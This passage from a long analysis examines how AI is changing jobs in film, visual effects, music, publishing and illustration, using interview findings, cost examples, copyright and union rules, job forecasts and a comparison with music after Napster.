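| --- | --- | --- |
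| Wire removal | Erasing safety wires and filling in the background | Reliable |
| Rotoscoping | Cutting out a figure frame by frame | Reliable |
| Footage logging | Labelling clips so that an editor can find them | Reliable |
| Adapting music length | Making a track fit a scene | Reliable |
| Upscaling | Increasing an image's resolution | Reliable |
| Precise colour grading | Giving a scene the intended colours and mood | Difficult |
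| Character movement | Making a movement serve the story | Difficult |
| Matching a director's vision | Producing one particular shot, not just a plausible one | Difficult |

Rotoscoping shows why automation is attractive. A ten-second shot at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, and an artist may have to trace an actor's outline in each one. Someone still has to check the AI's version for errors such as a flickering edge, but checking is usually much faster than tracing.

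Matching a director's intention is harder because there is no simple test for it. A generated street may look real but have the wrong mood or fail to match the previous shot. The artist then has to work out what is wrong and either repair the image or try again.

None of the people Otis College interviewed described AI as replacing an entire role. Software developers had handed the most work to AI. Several said it now wrote most of their code, but they still had to decide what to build and keep the code maintainable.

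The interviews are useful for understanding how AI changes the work, but not for estimating how many jobs it has removed. People who lost their jobs and left the industry were less likely to take part, and the sample didn't focus on journalists, screenwriters or broadcasters.

A study by Erickson, which Palmedo and colleagues cite, also found that people were involved at every stage of making six creative works, including a short story and a pop song. Some of their work was new, such as choosing training data and editing the AI's output, and much of it went uncredited.

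### When does correction cancel the saving?

The owner of a visual effects company told Otis College that a high-profile television production had 15 artists "fixing the AI", and that their pay "negates any savings".

In a hypothetical example, 20 artists can finish a set of shots by hand in ten days, at $500 a day each:

20 × 10 × $500 = $100,000

With AI, the company spends $5,000 on software, and 15 artists spend ten days correcting the results:

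$5,000 + 15 × 10 × $500 = $80,000

The company saves $20,000. But if correction takes 13 days instead of ten, using AI costs more than doing the work by hand:

$5,000 + 15 × 13 × $500 = $102,500

The two methods cost the same when correction takes about 12.7 days. The AI version then needs 190 days of artists' work, compared with 200 by hand. So when correction takes long enough to cancel the saving, it also prevents most of the job losses, because nearly all the money still goes to artists.

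If the tools improve so that five artists can correct everything in ten days, the cost falls to $30,000 and the same shots need only a quarter of the work. A company that still spent its whole $100,000 budget could then make 3.3 times as many shots, which would take about 167 days of work, only a sixth less than before. The effect on jobs therefore depends on how much correction the AI needs and on whether studios use the savings to make more.

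The owner's phrase "negates any savings" only means that AI was no cheaper than traditional methods. Otis College goes further and says the production spent more on supervising AI than the work would have cost by those methods. The owner also seems to be describing someone else's production, and runs a business that AI could threaten.

### Have better tools removed these limits?

The interviews took place in late 2025 and early 2026, so they describe older tools than studios had by December 2026. Otis College argues that the need for supervision is "not a bug that better models will fix", because AI models produce whatever is most typical of their training data, while a director wants something specific.

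This argument is weak because a model's output depends on its instructions as well as its training data. An artist can give it reference images or tell it to change only one part of a picture, and a studio can train a model further on its own footage. In July 2025, before the interviews began, the AI company Runway released Aleph, a tool that can remove objects from existing footage or change its lighting in response to written instructions.

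Otis College also contradicts itself by predicting in its recommendations that the time people spend supervising AI, which it calls the "automation tax", will continue to fall. That prediction is more believable. The production with 15 artists correcting AI output would probably need fewer now.

Netflix seems to expect AI to become useful in filmmaking as well as advertising. Otis College reports that Netflix bought InterPositive, which makes an AI filmmaking tool, for $600 million.

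Some of the difficulty will remain even with excellent tools, because directors often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen a few versions, and someone has to choose between them. But a director or supervisor makes that choice, so it doesn't guarantee work for the artists who used to make each version by hand.

### How can a job disappear without a layoff?

A video editor told Otis College that there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, "but we heard all about these great tools that you could use". The company didn't hire an assistant for the next project, so nobody had to lose an existing job.

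This is an easy way to cut staff in film, where companies hire new crews for each production. Suppose a company usually hires four assistant editors for a series and now hires two. The previous four left when their contracts ended, as usual, so the company announces no layoffs and pays no severance, but there are two fewer jobs. If the company compares only its permanent staff from one year to the next, it may honestly report that AI had no effect on employment.

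The editor's story doesn't show that AI caused the assistant's job loss, though. The company may have cut the budget because it was making less money, then suggested AI tools as a way to cope. In that case the assistant's job would have gone anyway, and AI only made it possible for the editor to manage alone.

Hiring fewer assistants could affect careers beyond the initial loss of jobs, because assistants learn by working beside experienced editors. A company that stops hiring them may later struggle to find senior staff. Otis College says entry-level jobs are not yet shrinking on a large scale, though several people it interviewed were worried about this. Across the wider economy, young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations also fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

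### Why do companies and workers hide AI use?

The interviews support Politano's view that media companies keep quiet about AI partly because they fear public anger. An art director at a video game studio said the studio banned AI completely, partly because players were "pretty aggressively not into it". A competitor that used AI would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Workers have a different reason for keeping quiet about using AI. One video editor feared being "seen as expendable". An editor who finishes a day's work in four hours may get more work for the same pay, or the company may decide it needs fewer editors.

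Workers hiding their AI use is probably a bigger problem for the Census data than firms lying about theirs. The Bureau doesn't publish individual firms' answers, so firms have little reason to lie, but managers can't report AI use they don't know about. In the longer Census survey, 23% of firms said their workers used AI for their tasks, while only 18% said they used it in a business function. The 23% includes only the use managers know about, so the true figure is probably higher.

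### What does American copyright law protect?

Film, publishing and broadcasting companies earn much of their money from copyright, so they need to own what they make. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. The case was about a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its only author.

Using AI doesn't remove protection from a whole film, however. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office explained how it applies the rule:

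- Writing prompts alone does not normally make someone the author of what the AI generates, even if the prompts are detailed.
- People keep the rights to their own work, such as a script or drawing, when it remains recognizable in the result.
- A person can also have rights in the creative way they select, arrange or change AI material.

If a visual effects artist uses AI to remove a wire from a filmed scene, the studio still owns the copyright in the scene. If the studio uses AI to generate a monster for the film from a written prompt, the film as a whole can still have copyright, but the studio may be unable to stop a competitor from copying the monster.

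The law therefore gives companies a strong reason to hide AI-generated characters or scripts, but little reason to hide their use of AI for routine editing or office work. Hiding AI-generated material from the Copyright Office is risky, because applicants must disclose it if it makes up more than a trivial part of a work, and a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly left it out.

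The rule may also protect some jobs, because a studio that wants to own its characters has a reason to pay people to design them or substantially change what AI produces.

### Which companies have linked cuts to AI?

Clear cases of AI replacing people are rare. One of the clearest is the British magazine that stopped buying Bagwell's short stories, but that case doesn't count toward the American payroll losses.

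It is less clear whether AI replaced people at Business Insider. When the company announced cuts in May 2025, its chief executive also told employees that it was going "all-in on AI". But the company had lost search traffic, which gave it a reason to cut staff even if AI couldn't do their work.

King, the studio behind the mobile game *Candy Crush*, planned to lay off about 200 people in 2025. Staff told the trade site MobileGamer.biz that AI tools they had helped build would replace some of them, but King did not publicly give AI as the reason for the layoffs.

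Companies' statements can understate or overstate the role of AI. A studio may hide its use of AI from audiences, while an executive may tell investors that AI made cuts possible because this sounds better than blaming falling sales. In a survey that Lichtenberg describes, chief financial officers expected AI-attributed layoffs in 2026 to be nine times as high as public data suggested. Their forecast covers all industries, and companies could attribute a layoff to AI even when it was not the main cause.

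### How far do union contracts limit replacement?

The contracts that ended Hollywood's 2023 strikes restrict how studios can use AI in writing and acting. Under the writers' contract:

- Studios can't treat AI as a writer or count its output as source material, which could reduce a human writer's credit and pay.
- They can't require writers to use AI.
- They must tell writers when material they provide came from AI.

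The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many series, which limits staff cuts whatever the reason for them.

The actors' contract requires studios to get consent and pay for digital copies of performers. A studio that wants to use an entirely synthetic performer in place of a human actor must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

These contracts ran until the middle of 2026, so they covered most of the years in which film lost jobs. They made it harder for studios to replace screenwriters and actors directly with AI, which may help explain why studios used it elsewhere. But they didn't require studios to order more series, and they didn't cover newspaper reporters or most designers.

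Film crews have a separate contract, in which their union, IATSE, won a rule in 2024 that studios can't make members write AI prompts if doing so would displace another member. The rule protects people who already have jobs better than it protects assistants who never get hired.

### The forecast of 204,000 disrupted jobs

CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (January 2024) forecast that AI would disrupt about 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. This is close to Politano's count of more than 200,000 lost jobs, but the two numbers measure different things.

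CVL Economics, a research firm, surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries in November and December 2023. Almost two-thirds expected AI to help consolidate or replace job titles in their division within three years. The firm combined these expectations with estimates of how exposed each occupation's tasks were to AI.

| Industry | Jobs in 2023 | Jobs disrupted by 2026 | Share |
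| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 118,500 | 21.4% |
| Gaming | 390,500 | 52,400 | 13.4% |
| Music and sound recording | 21,300 | 1,800 | 8.4% |
| The other three industries | not given | about 31,100 | not given |
| Total | not given | 203,800 | not given |

"Disrupted" jobs include those that AI might consolidate or replace with different ones, as well as those it might eliminate. If a studio merged two editing jobs into one, both could count as disrupted even though only one had disappeared. CVL Economics also calls these jobs "displaced", which encourages readers to confuse disruption with job loss.

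The survey answers are hard to interpret, too. Three-quarters of respondents said AI had already supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division, but only a quarter of the businesses had a generative AI programme in place. CVL Economics counts 72% of the businesses as "early adopters" by including those still planning or in the early stages. A manager's belief that AI will replace some job titles also doesn't show how many people will lose work, so the total depends heavily on CVL Economics' assumptions.

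The forecast and the actual losses cover different industries and periods. About a quarter of the jobs forecast to be disrupted were in gaming, which Politano's count of lost film, broadcasting and publishing jobs leaves out. His count also starts in 2022, more than a year before the survey, so it includes many jobs lost before the executives made their predictions.

The film figures match even more closely, with 118,500 jobs predicted to be disrupted and 120,000 lost, but the losses didn't follow the expected pattern. About a third of the film and television executives expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers, who work mostly in post-production. But film and TV production, which includes location crews, lost a larger share of its jobs than post-production, distribution and music companies did as a group.

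## Does music after Napster show what comes next?

Music after Napster is a poor guide to what AI will do to most creative jobs. When recordings became almost free, growth in ticket sales for the biggest concert tours replaced only about a third of the lost record sales. People who heard a pirated song could become fans of the band and buy a ticket, but a song made by AI may have no performer to see. Few people in film, illustration or journalism have anything like a concert to sell.

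### Politano's comparison

After discussing the job losses, Politano looks back at how the internet changed the music business:

1. Around 2000, people used the file-sharing service Napster to download songs for free from albums that cost about $15, sometimes before the albums reached the shops.
2. Record companies, represented by the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), sued Napster, and the band Metallica and other artists brought their own suits. The record companies won, and Napster went bankrupt.
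3. File-sharing continued anyway, because record companies couldn't catch every illegal upload. The threat of piracy limited what they could charge.
4. Songs eventually lost so much value that Spotify and Apple Music could offer enormous catalogues for a small monthly fee.
5. Recordings increasingly served to advertise concerts and merchandise, which provided a growing share of musicians' income.

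Politano uses this history to understand what could happen to the arts, which is more cautious than forecasting what will happen. Most steps in the history are easy to check against revenue figures.

### How much did recorded music lose?

American record sales peaked at $14.6 billion in 1999, according to the RIAA's *2005 Year-End Statistics*. They fell by 2% in 2000, 4% in 2001 and 8% in 2002, so the damage built up over several years. Bass (2025), in *2024 Year-End Revenue Report*, gives a total of $17.7 billion for 2024, which is 21% more than in 1999. But consumer prices rose by 88% over the same period, according to the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026):

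1999 sales in 2024 prices: $14.6 billion × (313.7 ÷ 166.6) ≈ $27.5 billion

2024 sales compared with 1999: 17.7 ÷ 27.5 ≈ 0.64

After inflation, record sales were therefore about 36% lower in 2024. The actual fall may be smaller, because the RIAA values CDs at list price and shops often sold them for less.

Politano overstates the decline by writing that streaming revenue "pales in comparison" to physical sales in the 1990s even without adjusting for inflation. Streaming brought in $14.9 billion in 2024, slightly more than all recorded music did in 1999. Adjusted for inflation, streaming revenue was a little over half the 1999 total.

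A change in the RIAA's method may have caused the mistake. In 2025 the RIAA switched from reporting retail values to wholesale values, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026). The RIAA's *Year End Revenue 2025* (2026) puts streaming revenue at $9.5 billion wholesale. Comparing that with the 1999 retail figure would understate streaming by about a third. In 2024, the wholesale value of CDs and vinyl was about 65% of their retail value. If the ratio was the same in 1999, sales that year were worth about $9.5 billion wholesale, almost exactly what streaming earned in 2025.

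Politano is right that music has become cheap. A $15 album in 2000 would cost about $29 in mid-2026 prices, and a month of Spotify costs $12.99. But a year's subscription costs as much as five of those albums, so someone who used to buy two CDs a year may now spend more. The industry lost the most revenue from its keenest customers, who pay no more for a subscription than anyone else. McGlynn (2026), in *How Artists and Fans Became Powerless*, recalls that in 2003 the journalist David Hepworth described to British record companies a type of customer who would spend about £50 on CDs and DVDs in one visit after payday.

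### Did concerts make up for it?

The table compares record sales with ticket sales for the 100 biggest tours in North America, all in 2025 prices. The concert figures come from Pollstar's *Tina Shakes Her Money-Maker* and *2025 Year End Business Analysis* (2025).

| | 1999 | Latest year | Change | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded music, retail value | $28.2 billion | $18.1 billion (2024) | −$10.0 billion | −36% |
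| Top 100 tours | $2.4 billion | $5.8 billion (2025) | +$3.4 billion | +138% |

Ticket sales grew by about a third as much as record sales fell. Counting smaller tours and merchandise would raise that fraction. Musicians also usually keep more of the price of a ticket than of a CD, so their income probably recovered better than these totals suggest.

Concerts were already booming before file-sharing could have had much effect, so something else must have started the boom. Average ticket prices for the 50 biggest tours rose 30% between 1998 and 1999, from $33.59 to $43.63, according to Pollstar's *Concert Ticket Prices Stabilize For The Moment*, and Napster only appeared in 1999. The boom continued as record sales fell. *Concert Tour Success in North America* (2008) puts total concert revenue at $1.3 billion in 1997 and $3.1 billion in 2005.

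There is better evidence that file-sharing helped less famous musicians. Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen, in *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution*, found that file-sharing reduced album sales but increased concert revenue for small artists, perhaps because more people heard of them. It had a negligible effect on big stars' concert revenue, so it can't explain much of the later growth in stadium tours.

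Higher prices account for most of that growth. The average ticket for a top tour cost $43.75 in 2000 (about $82 in 2025 prices) and $134 in 2025. Dividing total sales by the average price suggests the number of tickets sold rose by only about a quarter. Higher prices can make a touring band much richer without creating many jobs, since a full arena needs about the same number of ushers and sound engineers whatever the tickets cost.

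Ticket sales may also be approaching a limit. *Mid-Year Business Analysis* (Allen and Gensler, 2026) reports that the top 100 artists' ticket revenue rose by 12.3% worldwide in the first half of Pollstar's 2026 season but by only 0.1% in North America. MIDiA Research's *How touring pits artists against their own fans* argues that many of the most devoted fans can no longer afford to go to concerts.

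The effect on employment is much harder to check because the official monthly figures usually combine sound recording with film and leave out self-employed musicians. CVL Economics put employment in music and sound recording at only 21,300 jobs in 2023. With so few jobs in music, even a complete recovery in the industry's revenue would be weak evidence that film could regain the 100,000 or more jobs it has lost.

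### Copying a song and making a new one

Napster's users copied existing songs, which gave Metallica a clear legal claim. An AI system can produce a new heavy metal song without copying any particular recording, and copyright doesn't protect a musical style. The main legal dispute is therefore whether AI companies may train their systems on copyrighted music without permission.

Winning that dispute would help record companies get paid, but it wouldn't stop people from generating music with AI. AI companies could license recordings for training and keep producing songs that compete with those recordings. The RIAA already promotes such licensing, according to Music Business Worldwide. McGlynn argues that these deals leave individual musicians with little power, because an AI company needs a huge amount of music but can usually do without any one artist's songs. A star whose name or voice customers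 specifically want would be in a stronger position.

AI also affects demand differently from piracy. A pirated copy of an album sounds much the same as the CD, so someone who downloads it has little reason to buy the CD. An AI song is a poor replacement for a new album by a listener's favourite band. The threat from AI is probably greatest where people don't care who made something, such as background music for studying or a stock photo for a company brochure.

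But piracy also gave musicians free publicity, which AI songs don't. Someone who liked a pirated Metallica track could buy a ticket to see the band. *Mark My Words* (2026), an opinion piece on the music site Hypebot, predicts the end of the "artist economy" if making a song no longer requires an artist. MIDiA Research's *Music as a Cultural Infrastructure Business* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that when recorded music is abundant, its value may lie in artists, venues and local scenes.

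Both could be right about different musicians, because recordings can advertise a tour only if people know who made them. A singer with devoted fans may gain from being recognizably human, but a composer of music for advertisements has no fans to bring to a concert.

### What could other creative workers sell?

BBVA OpenMind's *The Internet's Influence on the Production and Consumption of Culture* distinguishes art that needs the artist and audience in the same place from art that people can distribute digitally. Musicians are unusual because they can make both kinds with largely the same skills. A guitarist who plays on an album can play the same songs on stage.

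Actors are in the position most similar to musicians', since they can work in theatre. Film editors and camera operators can't perform their work for a paying crowd. Studios can earn more from theme parks and merchandise when films make less money, but this mostly pays for ride operators and toy designers, so a studio could survive while its film crews lost their jobs. Cinemas are the film industry's closest equivalent to concerts, but they have been losing jobs too, and they create work for film crews only if studios keep making films.

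Illustrators can sell original paintings, signed prints or drawings made in person at fan conventions. This depends on buyers caring who made the picture, and they rarely care who made the logos and social media posts that many designers are paid to produce. Few illustrators have a large enough following to live off original work.

Journalism has better options. Condé Nast increased its revenue in 2025, helped by subscriptions and events, even as it lost search traffic. A newspaper can also charge for reporting that AI can't produce from existing text, such as an account of last night's council meeting. But events favour writers and publications people already know, and a local paper may have too few readers to support events or subscriptions.

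Schrecker argues in *Why is pop culture dying?* that the internet also made film studios, record labels and publishers less willing to take risks on new names, because almost free entertainment reduced their profits. The five highest-grossing films of 2025 all came from existing franchises, and several large publishers closed young adult fiction imprints after the pandemic. The film charts are weak evidence that falling profits caused this, since audiences may simply like sequels. But if Schrecker is right, AI could make it harder for newcomers to find backing even if the total money in the arts holds up.

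### How much new work is AI producing?

AI has greatly increased the amount of new music and writing on sale. McLennan (2026), in *Creative Markets are being Swamped*, quotes *Publishers Weekly* figures on books registered in the United States with an ISBN, the standard identification number.

| Type of book | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-published | 2.5 million | more than 3.5 million | +38.7% |
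| Traditionally published | 602,428 | 642,242 | +6.6% |
| Total | about 3.1 million | more than 4 million | +32% |

Self-publishing accounts for about 96% of the increase. The true number of new books is lower than these totals, because a paperback and an e-book of the same novel can have separate ISBNs.

A spokesman for Bowker, the company that issues the numbers, said the main reason is that authors can now buy every publishing service they need, at a quality comparable to that of traditional publishers. He said cheap printing on demand also lets them publish without paying for a stock of books. Bowker cannot reliably tell how many of the books AI wrote.

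A Columbia Law School study that McLennan cites allows a rough estimate. It examined 14,419 self-published genre novels and stories that appeared on Amazon between 2023 and 2026. About 20% had a substantial amount of AI text, meaning a quarter or more, and 2,168, or 15%, were mostly AI. If the same was true of all self-published books in 2025:

mostly AI: 0.15 × 3.5 million ≈ 525,000 books

increase in self-published books: 3.5 million − 2.5 million ≈ 1 million

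Books written mostly by AI could therefore account for about half of the increase if none had come out in 2024, but some did, so their actual contribution would be smaller. This calculation could easily be wrong. AI may be more common in guidebooks and other non-fiction than in novels, and software that detects AI text makes mistakes. AI can also help people publish books they wrote themselves, for instance by designing a cover, so it is partly responsible for the cheaper services that Bowker describes.

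Music streaming has even more AI material. The streaming service Deezer reported in mid-2026 that people were uploading 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads. At that rate, it would receive about 33 million a year. AI images also grew from 2.5% of Adobe Stock's library in May 2023 to almost half, or 313 million images, by April 2025.

An upload takes money from other musicians only if people, or bots posing as people, play it. Streaming services usually divide a pool of money among tracks according to how often people play them. Suppose a service pays out $100 million in a month:

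| AI share of uploads | AI share of plays | Left for human musicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | $99 million |
| 50% | 20% | $80 million |

Deezer's upload figure is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much human musicians have lost. In *Lessons about Value and AI from the Digital Revolution*, McLennan (2026) argues that the flood of AI music also makes human artists harder to find. This could hurt a new band that relies on recommendations, even if hardly anyone listens to AI music. It would affect a famous singer much less, because fans search for famous singers by name.

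The flood has not yet reduced Americans' total spending on recorded music. Wholesale revenue rose by 6.9% to $6 billion in the first half of 2026, about twice the rate of inflation, according to the RIAA's *Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue Report* (2026). Streaming grew by 4.7%. Vinyl revenue rose by 18% and CD revenue by 59%, which fits the idea that some fans will pay more for something physical from an artist they like. Employment at American book publishers has also risen since 2022, despite the growth in self-publishing. AI may still have shifted money between artists without changing either total.

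### Florida's reply

Richard Florida, who doubted Politano's figures, also told Gioino that AI would not eliminate creative jobs and would make some creative work more valuable. He argued that AI is automating manual and cognitive work while raising the value of social and entrepreneurial skills. Because people with those skills tend to gather in large cities, he expects cities such as New York and San Francisco to become more important. In his view, AI threatens what he calls "grind-out jobs" but benefits people who come up with ideas and bring others together.

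The two men disagree partly because they are counting different things. Florida's creative class has always included scientists, engineers and many other professionals, so it could keep growing while film and publishing shrink and people such as film editors lose work.

Large cities have not protected film workers so far. Gioino reports that about 41,000 film and TV workers in Los Angeles left the industry between 2022 and 2024. New York City also lost a larger share of its film and sound recording jobs than the rest of the country outside California. These losses don't disprove Florida's prediction, because it covers many kinds of work besides film, and filming moved away from Los Angeles for reasons unrelated to AI. But they are evidence against assuming that creative jobs are safer in big cities.

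### Where would beginners learn?

If AI takes the routine work, it may also take the jobs in which people learn to do more valuable work. The sociologists Petre and Ticona make this argument in *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, after a year of conversations with writers, actors, artists and others. They think the "creative grunt work" that AI can replace most quickly is also what pays new artists and helps them improve.

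The illustrator Karla Ortiz supported herself early in her career by colouring comics and making art for video game companies. She came from a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico and says she could not have lived as an artist without those jobs. She says many people can't find such jobs today because employers use AI.

Petre and Ticona also respond to the claim that AI will replace average workers and spare the best by pointing out that most great artists were once average. A writer who is unremarkable at 25 may be excellent at 45, but only after years of practice that someone has to pay for. Even if Florida is right that top creative work will become more valuable, fewer people may be able to do it in 20 years.

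The economist Paul Ormerod counters in *The economics of superstars* that the arts are inherently unequal, and that technology is not the reason. Petre and Ticona agree that the inequality came first, since there have always been more people who want to make art than paid jobs making it. They claim that AI could make the inequality worse by removing the jobs that let people without family money or connections get started. Ormerod's point doesn't answer this, because an unequal profession can become more unequal.

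AI could also help some beginners. A young director can now make a short film with effects that once required a studio, and a first-time novelist can publish without an agent. These projects provide practice but no wages, and the director may learn less than an assistant working beside an experienced editor. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with Petre and Ticona's concern, but most of that evidence comes from outside the arts.

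The growth in concert revenue has not reached the small venues where new bands usually start. At venues with 750 seats or fewer, average ticket revenue fell by 18.6% over three years to $10,627 a show in 2025, according to Pollstar. At stadiums and other large sites, it rose by 19% in 2025 alone, to $7.1 million. Allen and Gensler report that many small and medium-sized venues are struggling to cover their costs, and that some artists have given up touring because they can't make a profit.
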